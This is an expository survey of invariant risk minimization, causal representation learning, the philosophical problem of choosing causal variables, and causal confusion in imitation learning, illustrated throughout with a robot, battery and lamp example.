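Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee only for linear representations. Suppose the input has $d$ dimensions and the representation keeps $r$ independent features. If there are more than $d - r + d/r$ training environments, and they differ enough from each other, a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant across all valid environments. This holds even if the input is a scrambled mixture of causes and effects, and it doesn't require a causal graph over the input. But for an image with 10,000 pixels and a representation that keeps 10 features, the theorem requires about 11,000 environments.

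Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found a weaker requirement and proved that it cannot be weakened further. In their model, a label comes with two groups of features. Its relation to the *invariant* features is the same in every environment, while its relation to the *environmental* features changes between environments. For linear representations, IRM recovers the predictor that uses only the invariant features if there are more environments than environmental dimensions. Otherwise, the best solution to the ideal objective also uses environmental features.

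A version with two cues shows why. Suppose the robot also has a microphone, and its camera shows the gauge only as a blur, so other cues could still improve the prediction. When the battery is low in building A, the lamp is on average 2 units brighter and a fan is 1 unit louder. In building B, the lamp is 1 unit brighter and the fan 2 units louder. The random variation around these averages and the share of low batteries are the same in both buildings. Neither cue is invariant, but the sum of brightness and loudness rises by 3 units in both buildings, so one classifier on that sum is optimal in both. IRM keeps the sum because it satisfies the constraint and lowers the error. Adding a third building in which each cue rises by 2 units would rule out the sum, because it would rise by 4 there, and no other mixture of the two cues would work in all three buildings.

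Raw images probably contain far more than two cues of this kind, and investigators seldom have hundreds of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and have a lower error than the invariant predictor in every environment where those features are informative enough. They assume unlimited data and an exact solution of the ideal objective, so better optimization would not help. Because this predictor is not invariant across all environments, their result shows that invariance in a few environments does not guarantee invariance in all of them.

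With nonlinear representations, no simple count of environments is enough to ensure that IRM learns only the invariant features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training environments but, like ERM, also uses the environmental features everywhere else. As the number of environmental dimensions grows, the share of training data on which this predictor differs from the invariant one becomes exponentially small, and so does its IRM penalty. In a test environment some distance from the training environments, it matches the ERM solution on almost every case. If the relation between the environmental features and the label is reversed strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong more than 97 percent of the time.

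The proof shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. The proof still shows that a small penalty on the training data is no evidence of invariance far from that data. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the training environments would have to roughly cover the possible ones, and that ERM would then do about as well as IRM.

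### The gap between the ideal and the practical version

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem by reducing Colored MNIST to two bits and a label of $+1$ or $-1$. One bit stands for the digit and disagrees with the label with probability 0.1. The other stands for the color and disagrees with the label with probability 0.2 in one training environment, 0.25 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment. The table compares ERM, the ideal objective and the solution that IRMv1 approaches as $\lambda$ goes to infinity. Every predictor except the last guesses the sign that the digit indicates, so their outputs differ only in confidence.

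| Predictor | Confidence if digit and color agree | Confidence if they disagree | Loss in training | Loss in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with infinite $\lambda$ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 |

The ideal objective ignores the color. IRMv1 depends on it even more than ERM does, although the penalty is supposed to remove such features, because the penalty measures only whether multiplying all the outputs by a common factor would help. In the first training environment, the correct values are 0.946 when the bits agree and 0.385 when they disagree. IRMv1's predictions are slightly overconfident in the first case and underconfident in the second. The two mistakes cancel in both training environments, so the penalty is zero. The ideal constraint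 would detect both mistakes because it allows a separate correction for each output value.

Adding training environments doesn't close this gap if the color disagrees with the label less than 28 percent of the time in each one, because IRMv1 still arrives at the same solution. The ideal objective finds the right answer with only two environments, so the failure here comes from the way IRMv1 learns invariance, not from the idea of invariance.

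Strict invariance may not exist when probabilities are estimated from samples. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments on which both versions succeed and changed the flip probabilities by at most 0.005, about as much as sampling error might. The infinite-$\lambda$ solution then became the predictor that always outputs zero. $\lambda$ must therefore be large enough to remove spurious features, but a very large $\lambda$ may remove every feature. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$.

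The ideal objective can fail too. In another example from the paper, two features $X_1$ and $X_2$ can each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. The average of the target is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone, in every environment, but no predictor that uses both features is invariant. A parameter $\theta$ determines how often $X_2$ is zero. The loss is always 0.47 with the first feature and $0.47 + 0.09\theta$ with the second. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM picks $X_2$. But in other environments $\theta$ can rise to almost 1/3. $X_2$ is then nearly always zero, and the loss of the predictor that uses it reaches 0.50, no better than guessing zero every time. IRM fails here because both predictors are invariant and it chooses between them by training error, not because of the penalty or a shortage of environments.

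### Other definitions of invariance

One response is to favor predictors whose error itself stays the same across environments. Risk extrapolation (REx), which David Krueger and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this by penalizing the variance of the error. In the last example, this would favor $X_1$, whose loss is 0.47 in every environment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) studies a related method, which minimizes the error at a high quantile of the environments. As the quantile approaches the worst case, this method converges to the predictor with the lowest error among those whose error is equal in every environment, if one exists. The work also gives conditions under which this predictor is the causal one.

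However, equal error is the wrong criterion in the three-variable example. The regression on the cause has an error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other because the noise in $Y$ changes. The ERM solution, which depends almost entirely on the effect, has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. Because these errors are both lower and closer to equal, REx would choose the effect. Kamath and colleagues say that the right notion of invariance depends on what one knows about the full set of environments. The two examples support this, since a test that tolerates changes in the target's noise suits this one and a test that doesn't suits the other.

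In practice, REx may still be easier to use. *RMBRec* (2026), a paper on recommender systems, compared it with two versions of the gradient penalty and found it the most stable. But the theoretical limits still apply to REx, because Rosenfeld and colleagues extend all their theorems to this family of alternatives.

Another response, from a 2021 paper by Kartik Ahuja and others, combines the invariance constraint with an *information bottleneck*, which limits how much information about the input the representation may keep. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, cite that paper for guarantees in classification, which hold under more specific assumptions than the original theory made for regression. An extra constraint can exclude some bad solutions, but researchers need a reason to believe it suits the problem.

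### Comparisons with well-tuned training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written the original IRM paper, later compared nine methods, including ERM and IRM, in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They introduced DomainBed, a set of seven image datasets, each with several environments, and trained 45,900 networks, holding out one environment at a time for testing. With modern networks and careful tuning, ERM had an average accuracy of 67.0 percent and IRM 66.0 percent. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three procedures they used for choosing settings.

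This result damages the case for IRM as a general-purpose tool, but it is weaker evidence against the idea of invariance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every dataset except Colored MNIST, the environments change what the images look like but probably not how images relate to labels. For example, one environment might contain photographs and another cartoons. If the best prediction for each image is the same in every environment, ERM and IRM have the same target predictor.

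Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, make this precise by comparing how much data ERM and IRM need. If only the distribution of inputs changes, the two methods converge to the same solution and need similar amounts of data. If the input includes effects of the target, or variables that share a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, they prove that a version of IRM with some slack in its constraint comes close to the right predictor. By their bound, halving the remaining distance takes about sixteen times as much data. The number of environments must also grow with the number of inputs, and much faster for polynomials of higher degree. They tested both methods on four versions of Colored MNIST. IRM did much better on the three with hidden causes or effects of the target, and about as well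 as ERM on the fourth, which had neither.

In DomainBed, the results on Colored MNIST depended on how the settings were chosen. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on spare data from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8 percent across the three choices of test environment and ERM averaged 52.0. When they used data from the test environment instead, the averages were 70.2 percent for IRM and 58.5 for ERM. Spare training data contains the same link between color and label as the rest of the training data, so settings under which the network uses color score well on it. IRM could learn to ignore color, but without access to the test environment nobody could tell which of its networks had done so. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a procedure for choosing its settings is incomplete.

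### Shortcuts in text

Earlier results on text were mixed as well. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM showed no consistent advantage on a 2021 benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. In another study from that year, IRM helped little when the environments were the natural genres of a text collection, but it helped more when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

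Grunenwald and colleagues built their environments in the second way. They used three datasets, in which the task was to judge whether book reviews were helpful, to sort news by topic, or to tell thrillers from romances by their plots. In each, they created a spurious feature in three ways: by inserting a word that depended on the label, by inserting a word that shared a hidden cause with the label, or by keeping only a biased selection of the texts. The feature's correlation with the label differed in strength between the two training environments and reversed in the test. When the inserted word depended on the label, for example, it agreed with the label 70 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and never in the test.

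IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. Its accuracy under training conditions was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM's, because it gave up a feature that works there. The advantage tended to grow with the difference in shortcut strength between the training environments. With no difference, the two environments are statistically identical and IRM reduces to ERM. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) describes a check that could be useful here. The check examines the features of a preliminary ERM model to see whether the environments expose any spurious variation.

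They also used a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in 397,000 online biographies. They resampled the data so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession 99 percent of the time in one training environment and 80 percent in the other, then reversed the link in the test data. Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.4 percent for ERM and 78.8 percent for IRMv1. IRMv1 did better on every pair, but its 47.1 percent on attorneys and paralegals was worse than guessing.

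IRMv1 does not list the features it learns, so finding out what a trained network uses takes a further experiment. In their last experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, mostly putting Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. They then tested ERM and IRMv1 on each review with no added name, with a name that matched its verdict, and with a name that did not. ERM's accuracy was 87.0 percent with the matching name and 57.4 percent with the misleading one. With $\lambda = 100$, IRMv1 scored 72.6 and 67.1 percent, so the name mattered much less. But on the unaltered reviews it scored 71.6 percent against ERM's 75.9, so it had also lost something useful. With $\lambda = 10$, IRMv1 was slightly more accurate than ERM over all the test reviews but still relied heavily on the names.

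This is the best evidence so far that IRMv1 can remove a spurious feature from real text, but the conditions were favorable. The researchers knew the shortcut and made its strength vary. They also trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which kept the learning problem simple. A single shortcut is probably close to a single environmental dimension, and by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count, two environments are enough for one dimension. An investigator using a camera-equipped robot in two buildings would not know how many cues differ between the buildings.

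## Causal representation learning and the choice of variables

Invariant causal prediction tests a list of features drawn up in advance, and invariant risk minimization learns features for one target without listing them. The goal of causal representation learning is to recover the list itself from raw observations, such as the robot's camera images. This means finding the variables that produced the observations and usually also the causal relations among those variables.

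In the standard setup, a few *latent* (not directly observed) variables $z$ follow a structural causal model, and a *mixing function* $f$ turns them into the observation, $x = f(z)$. For the robot, $z$ might contain the battery level, the lamp's brightness and the camera's angle, and $x$ is the image. The learner receives only $x$ and trains an *encoder*, a function that should recover $z$ from $x$.

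### What "identifiable" means

Latent variables are *identifiable* if, with unlimited data, every model that fits the data and satisfies the stated assumptions recovers the same variables, up to a stated ambiguity. Some ambiguity always remains because images don't contain the variables' names or units. In *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024) sort the identifiability guarantees in the literature by how much ambiguity they allow.

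| Guarantee | What stays open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affine-identifiability | The order of the variables, and the scale and zero point of each | Percent charged or percent drained |
| Element-identifiability | The order, and any smooth, invertible re-expression of each variable separately | Charge or voltage, which rises unevenly with charge |
| Block-identifiability | Any smooth, invertible mixing within a group of variables | Battery level and temperature scrambled together, with no trace of the lamp |

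A block-identified group of features contains all the information about the true group and none about anything else. Either of the first two guarantees would be enough to ask whether the robot's behavior tracks its battery, but the third is enough only if the battery and the lamp are in different blocks.

### Why passive data are not enough

Suppose the lamp runs on a timer, so its brightness $l$ is independent of the battery level $b$, and both follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define their sum and difference, scaled to keep the variance at 1:

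$$s = \frac{b + l}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad d = \frac{l - b}{\sqrt 2}$$

These are also independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. We have only rotated the axes by 45 degrees. Since $b$ and $l$ can be computed from $s$ and $d$, a model built on $s$ and $d$ predicts exactly the same images with the same frequencies. More images would not help us choose between the two models, and every other angle of rotation gives another model that fits equally well.

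Independent component analysis, a classical method, can recover independent variables that have been mixed linearly if they are not Gaussian. When the mixing is nonlinear, independence is not enough to recover them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that for any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. This holds even for uniform distributions, which a rotation would alter. The learner therefore needs *inductive biases*, built-in preferences for some solutions over others, that suit the data.

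Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 14,000 models using six methods on eight datasets. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels for the true factors.

### How interventions break the tie

Suppose a second building has the same lamp but batteries of very uneven age, which raises the variance of $b$ from 1 to 4. The battery and the lamp are still independent, and only the battery's distribution has changed. But $s$ and $d$ now both have variance 2.5, and their correlation is −0.6. An intervention on only one of them could not have caused these changes. If we assume that the buildings differ by an intervention on a single variable, we can rule out $s$ and $d$.

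Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, prove a general result of this kind for linear models in which the latent variables may affect one another. Their two-variable example fits the robot if the latent variables are the workload $w$ and the battery level $b$, each measured from its average:

$$w := \varepsilon_w, \qquad b := -w + \varepsilon_b$$

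Both noise terms have variance 1. Two sensors each report a mixture:

$$x_1 = 2w - 2b, \qquad x_2 = 2b - w$$

The analyst sees the two readings but knows none of these equations. The method uses the *precision matrix* $\Theta$, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the readings. In a linear model, $\Theta$ is a sum with one term for each latent variable's mechanism. An intervention on one variable replaces only that variable's term, so all the other terms cancel when the analyst subtracts $\Theta_0$, the precision matrix without intervention, from the precision matrix under the intervention.

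First, suppose the managers even out the schedule, which reduces the variance of the workload to 1/4. Then

$$\Theta_1 - \Theta_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ 3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has *rank* 1, meaning that all its rows lie along one direction, here (1, 1). That direction gives the combination $x_1 + x_2$, which equals $w$, so the analyst has found the workload up to scale.

The battery is still undetermined, because a model with two independent latent variables, $w$ and $b + w$, fits the data from both conditions just as well. Squires and colleagues show that passive data from a linear model always fit some set of independent latent variables, even if the true ones affect one another.

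Next, suppose someone charges the battery to a random level that has nothing to do with the workload, with variance 1. Then

$$\Theta_2 - \Theta_0 = -\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 5/2 \\ 5/2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 2, which happens only if the variable that changed has a latent cause. The model with independent variables is therefore wrong. To find the battery, note that the workload's term in $\Theta_2$ must be a multiple of the matrix of ones, since its direction is (1, 1), and that the remainder must have rank 1. Only one split satisfies both conditions:

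$$\Theta_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5/4 & 3/2 \\ 3/2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1/4 & 1/2 \\ 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The remainder points along (1/2, 1), and $x_1/2 + x_2$ is exactly $b$.

In general, passive data and one *perfect* intervention on each latent variable are enough to recover the variables and their causal graph, up to order and scale. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its causes. From softer interventions, which only change how a variable depends on its causes, the analyst can learn which variables lie upstream of which, but not the direct links. The analyst does not need to know which variable each intervention changed. In the worst case, however, a single missing intervention makes the answer ambiguous. If thirty latent variables lie behind the robot's images, the analyst may need thirty buildings, each changing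 exactly one mechanism.

The theorem also assumes at least as many sensor readings as latent variables. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that with fewer readings, one perfect intervention per latent variable is no longer enough when using only covariances. If the noise is non-Gaussian, higher-order cumulants can provide the missing information.

Squires and colleagues ran simulations with five latent variables and ten readings, and their method's errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. For a model fitted to gene activity in lung cancer cells, where the effects were weaker, they used between a million and a hundred million simulated samples.

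### Paired views and time series

Another kind of evidence comes from paired views, for example when the camera and a voltmeter record the same shifts. The image depends on the battery and the lamp, but the voltmeter's reading depends only on the battery. A learner trains one encoder for each instrument and requires their outputs to agree on every shift while keeping as much information as possible. The outputs can therefore agree only on the battery.

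The shared part may also be noisy. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) tests this on pairs of rendered images in which some factors had a correlation of about 0.9 between the two images and the rest varied at random. The learned features recovered most of the correlated factors up to a linear map and a shift. The method used to estimate entropy affected how well this worked and whether the features also captured irrelevant factors.

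In a time series, an action may change some latent variables at one step while the others evolve as usual. If someone presses the lamp's switch, the brightness jumps, but the battery keeps draining at its normal rate. Over many such steps, a learner can tell which variables the switch affects. Several of the proofs assume that no latent variable affects another within the same time step.

### A test on a real optical system

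Researchers mostly test these methods on simulated data, because they can score the results only if they know the true variables. *CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark of realistic simulated images and videos, describes a trade-off in the field between realism and precise evaluation. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) uses that benchmark because its true variables are known.

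Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, avoided the problem by testing on a physical device whose inputs they controlled. A lamp with red, green and blue lights shines through two rotating polarizers onto a camera, and other sensors measure the light and the angles. The latent variables are the three brightness levels and the two polarizer angles. They tested one method from each of the three families, and all three failed to recover the variables consistently.

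The interventional method, given 60,000 images from six environments, scored 0.29 for recovering the variables, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.89 when the researchers replaced the real images with noise-free synthetic ones made from the same inputs, so camera noise probably explains its failure on the real images. The time-series method explained on average only 9 percent of the variation in each variable with real data and 12 percent with synthetic data, so noise cannot be the main reason for its poor result.

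The method for paired views recovered the three colors by matching the images to the light sensors. It could not recover the angles, although the angle sensors measure them almost perfectly. An ordinary network with the same architecture learned to predict the angles from the images when trained with the correct values as labels, so the images did contain the information. Gamella and colleagues could not determine whether the architecture, the training or the amount of data caused the failure.

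The researchers chose the causal relations among the inputs, so the test covers only the step from variables to images. A single method also cannot represent its whole family. But this device is much simpler than a robot in a building, and a method that fails on the device is unlikely to work for the robot. On the same kind of device, Zhang and colleagues had more success with the easier problem of selecting causes from a given list. They supplied eleven measured variables and asked which affect an infrared sensor. Their method was effective at finding the five true causes, while a competing method based on neural networks found none.

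### Invariances that need not be causal

Yao and colleagues argue that the theories behind these methods share one principle. Each method starts with observations known to have something in common and searches for features that preserve what they share.

| Data | What stays the same | In the robot's world |
|---|---|---|
| Paired views | The values of the shared variables | The camera and the voltmeter record the same charge |
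| Interventions | The distribution of every variable that is not downstream of the change | Older batteries leave the lamp's brightness distributed as before |
| Time series | How the unaffected variables depend on the previous step | The battery drains as usual after someone switches the lamp |

Their theorem requires the encoder's selected features to satisfy the known invariance and to keep all the information about the variables that invariance covers. An encoder that meets both requirements block-identifies those variables if mixing in any other variable would break the invariance. About 30 earlier results follow as special cases, though one line of work based on independent component analysis does not fit the scheme. Variables that no invariance covers generally remain unidentified.

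The theorem does not require the invariance to come from a causal intervention. To show this, Yao and colleagues simulated a chain $z_1 \to z_2 \to z_3$ and replaced $z_2$ with unrelated random values, while $z_3$ continued to depend on the old ones. This is like altering the battery gauge readings in the records after the shift is over. The replacement makes no sense as an intervention on $z_2$, because changing a cause should change its effects. But it did not change the distributions of $z_1$ and $z_3$, and an existing type of interventional method still recovered both. The learned features explained 86 and 87 percent of their variation, compared with 7 percent for $z_2$.

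This weakens the claim that causality supplies the right features. Interventions are a good source of invariances, because changing one mechanism in a modular system leaves the others unchanged, but other sources work too. Learning which variables affect which still requires causal assumptions. To find the variables themselves, the investigator must know which observations share an invariance, and this knowledge partly determines which variables the method finds. For example, if the robot had two instruments that both responded to the combined brightness of the gauge and the lamp, the shared variable would be the sum $s$, and the theorem would identify $s$.

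Yao and colleagues also applied the principle to real videos of ants to estimate how exposure to a chemical changes grooming. They trained a classifier to recognize grooming and penalized differences in its error between experiments. With a moderate penalty, the bias in the estimated effect fell from about 100 percent of the true effect to 20 percent. This shows that a known invariance can be useful in practice, but it doesn't test whether the method finds the true latent variables, because nobody knows what they are for these videos.

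### Gerrymandered variables

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar problem about ordinary predicates. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and observed, or blue and unobserved. Every emerald anyone has observed is both green and grue, yet we expect the unobserved ones to be green. Goodman's challenge is to explain why we may generalize from "green" but not from "grue."

A feature of this kind can pass a test of invariance. In the earlier example with two buildings, a lit lamp usually meant a low battery in building A and a full one in building B, so the lamp failed the test. We can call a shift *blamp* if the lamp is on in building A or off in building B. If the battery is low half the time in each building, the robot finishes 36.5 percent of blamp shifts and 88.5 percent of the others in both buildings, so redefining the spurious feature has made it invariant.

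Warren (2021) reports in *Gruesome Counterfactuals* that one of the most popular replies to Goodman is that an observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. The same reply works for blamp. If a shift is moved from A to B without changing the battery or the lamp, it stops being blamp, but the robot's chance of finishing stays the same. More data can also rule out blamp. If the batteries in B are older and low 80 percent of the time, the robot finishes 32 percent of blamp shifts there and 75 percent of the others, so blamp no longer passes the test.

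However, a whole system of variables is harder to dismiss than a single odd one. *Green and grue causal variables* starts from Peter Spirtes's result that two different sets of variables, each translatable into the other, can describe the same causal system equally well. This suggests that there is no single correct set. The paper extends the result to linear structural equations and examines whether the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could help us choose between sets. The workload example illustrates the problem, since $w$ and $b + w$ carry exactly the same information as $w$ and $b$.

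Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, accepts that causal conclusions often depend on the variables a researcher uses, but holds that some choices are better than others. He defends several criteria based on what interventions can do. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses one such criterion using the example of total cholesterol. This total combines LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, with HDL, which lowers it. "Raise total cholesterol" is therefore ambiguous, because the effect depends on how much each component changes. The sum of battery charge and lamp brightness has the same defect, because charging the battery helps the robot finish and turning up the lamp does not.

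Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, objects that the interventionist account puts too few effective constraints on variables. As a result, it either cannot favor the more abstract explanations that sciences such as biology use, or favors abstraction too much. Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, argues that Woodward's criteria are difficult to apply in fields whose concepts are themselves in dispute. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, proposes justifying the choice of variables by the limits of the available measurements and data. This is sensible, but it makes the list of variables depend on the instruments at hand.

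### How people redefine causes

People also have to decide what to count as a cause. Patricia Cheng and her colleagues have long argued that people do this by looking for causes that operate the same way in every context. *Causal invariance as a tacit aspiration* (Park, McGillivray and colleagues, including Cheng, 2022) gives the example of someone who believes that dietary fiber prevents metabolic syndrome. Whole fruit lowers this person's blood sugar, but fresh juice with the same amount of fiber does not. The person can redefine the cause as fiber in intact cell walls instead of concluding that fiber works only sometimes. This explains both results, because intact cell walls keep the sugar from being absorbed too quickly.

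To notice such a failure, people need an expectation of what would happen if each cause kept its usual effect. For a quantity such as weight, the effects should add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, two independent causes that each produce it half the time should together produce it three quarters of the time. In two experiments, Park and colleagues found that adults' judgments matched the rule for the type of outcome they thought they were observing. This supports the claim that people have the right expectations, but not the further claim that they redefine causes when those expectations fail.

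*Nodes from Arrows*, a talk on human causal learning, addresses the second claim. Participants learned about some causes whose effects stayed the same when combined and others that interacted. When they applied this knowledge to new cases, they revised what they counted as the cause but kept the assumption of invariance. Rival theories predict that people will instead generalize by similarity or accept whatever rule of combination fits the data.

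These findings describe how people reason but do not show that they reason well. Park and colleagues give a reason to think they do: anyone who applies causal knowledge to a new situation already assumes that the cause will work there as it did before. They also say that a violation of this assumption shows when to revise the proposed cause but not how, which depends on the person's knowledge and imagination.

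### A rule or a circle

"Choose variables that make mechanisms invariant" is an empty rule if we may define variables however we like. For example, we could replace each lamp reading with the robot's chance of finishing given that reading in the current building, and call the result $V$. Whenever $V$ is 0.365, the robot finishes 36.5 percent of the time, in every building, because we defined $V$ that way. Wall color would also pass the invariance test if we recoded it the same way.

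The trick works because the definition of $V$ uses the results that $V$ is supposed to predict. If we must fix the definition before we see data from a new building, the rule can fail, and often does. Blamp fails once the batteries get older, and the first fiber hypothesis failed with juice. The revised hypothesis predicts that apple sauce will make metabolic syndrome worse and that guacamole will protect against it, since crushing the cell walls matters little in a fruit with hardly any fructose. Either prediction could be wrong.

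Squires and colleagues assume that each intervention changes one mechanism, but what counts as one mechanism depends on the variables, which raises a subtler concern about circularity. If one available intervention changed only the variance of $s$ and another changed only the variance of $d$, their method would return the sum and the difference, and this would be correct under their assumption. The battery and the lamp are the better choice because someone can replace the battery without touching the lamp, and switch the lamp without touching the battery. The rule is not circular, because this fact about the robot's hardware does not depend on how we describe it. But the rule's answer does depend on which changes can occur separately and on the environments in which we require invariance.

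Even then, the rule may leave several acceptable lists of variables. We could describe the battery by its charge or by the state of each of its cells, and the mechanisms might be equally invariant either way, so Franklin-Hall's worry about levels of detail remains. The rule also keeps the lamp on the list because the lamp can change independently of everything else, even though the robot has no reason to respond to it.

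## Which features a goal gives reason to respond to

A search for invariance with the return as its target finds, to a first approximation, the features that the robot's behavior should depend on. If the target is the robot's action instead, the search finds the features that the behavior does depend on.

### Two robots and two targets

Suppose two robots work in buildings A and B from the earlier example, where B has the older batteries and the reversed lamp. Both robots see the battery gauge and the lamp. One robot, the gauge-follower, goes to the charger when the gauge reads low. The other, the lamp-follower, goes when the lamp is on.

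| Share of shifts with a trip (%) | Gauge-follower in A | Gauge-follower in B | Lamp-follower in A | Lamp-follower in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 50 | 80 | 50 | 26 |
| Battery low / full | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 90 / 10 | 10 / 90 |
| Lamp on / off | 90 / 10 | 31 / 97 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

When the trip is the target, invariant causal prediction selects the battery for the gauge-follower and the lamp for the lamp-follower. This assumes that each robot keeps the same policy in both buildings, since changing the policy would intervene on the target.

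When the target is the return, the procedure selects the battery for both robots, provided each sometimes acts at random. The lamp-follower therefore depends on a feature, the lamp, that its return gives it no reason to use. The random trips are needed because without them the gauge-follower's records would include no cases of it skipping the charger on a low battery, so its trips would predict the return as well as its battery does.

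### Imitators that learn the wrong cause

This kind of mismatch can arise when a system learns by imitation. In *behavioral cloning*, a network trains on recordings of an expert to predict the expert's action from what the expert could observe. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network itself drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light is off, and it would drive better if it had never seen the dashboard.

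To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained networks on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One version of each task included the expert's previous action in the observation, as an extra number or a symbol on the screen. The other version replaced the number with random noise or left the screen unchanged. The networks had the same architecture and demonstrations, and all of them predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out data. As the number of demonstrations grew, the rewards of the networks that didn't see the previous action approached the expert's, while the networks that saw it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the networks that saw the previous action played worse even though they predicted the expert's actions more accurately.

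They also cite other researchers' study of driving in the video game GTA V. A network that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not, but it drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). This fits the same explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the controlled tasks because a history of positions also contains useful information and nobody changed the misleading part alone.

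Their remedy is to train a single network that can act on any subset of the features, and then find the right subset by intervention. They either ask the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets, or let the network act on different subsets and compare the returns. On the two control tasks, comparing returns identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and dropped the symbol for the previous action. The method needs separate features to choose from, which causal representation learning would ideally provide. Performance fell when the researchers scrambled the three inputs of one task with a fixed rotation.

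Comparing returns and asking the expert can pick out different features. If the expert has a useless habit of slowing down for billboards, asking the expert would identify billboards as a cause of braking, while comparing returns would favor ignoring them. The two methods agree only if the expert acts well by the same measure of return. Asking the expert did not work in the Atari games, and de Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is a poor proxy for reward.

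A later paper, *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), notes that de Haan and colleagues tested their remedy only in simplified settings with a planted nuisance feature. It focuses on the case where that feature is the previous action, and its method trains without acting in the environment. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary the state in which an episode starts and use the results to decide which features to hide from the imitator. Under their assumptions, the method never hides a feature that affects the expert, even if the goal gives no reason to respond to it, so an imitator could still learn the billboard habit.

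### Features that affect later rewards

The relevant causes of the return may lie several steps back. Researchers usually model repeated decisions as a *Markov decision process* (MDP), in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of the reward and the next state. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) study families of environments that share underlying states, dynamics and rewards but look different. For example, two kitchens may differ only in their wallpaper, which a dishwashing robot can ignore. A *block MDP* also requires every observation to reveal the underlying state.

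They describe what the robot may ignore by means of a *state abstraction*, a rule that sorts states into groups and treats each group as one state. The abstraction they want is a *model-irrelevance abstraction*, also called a *bisimulation*. If it puts states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group, then for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s_1, a) = R(s_2, a) \quad \text{and} \quad P(G \mid s_1, a) = P(G \mid s_2, a)$$

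Here $R$ is the expected reward, and $P(G \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state belongs to $G$. A robot that knows only the group can therefore predict its current and future rewards as well as one that knows the exact state.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, keeping the causal ancestors of the reward gives such an abstraction. The ancestors are the reward's direct causes, the causes of those causes, and so on. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle determine the current reward. The speeds of the cart and pole affect the next position and angle, so predicting the return requires all four. If our robot works many shifts in a row and the schedule affects tomorrow's battery, the schedule is also an ancestor. The lamp is still not one, because it doesn't affect the reward at any step.

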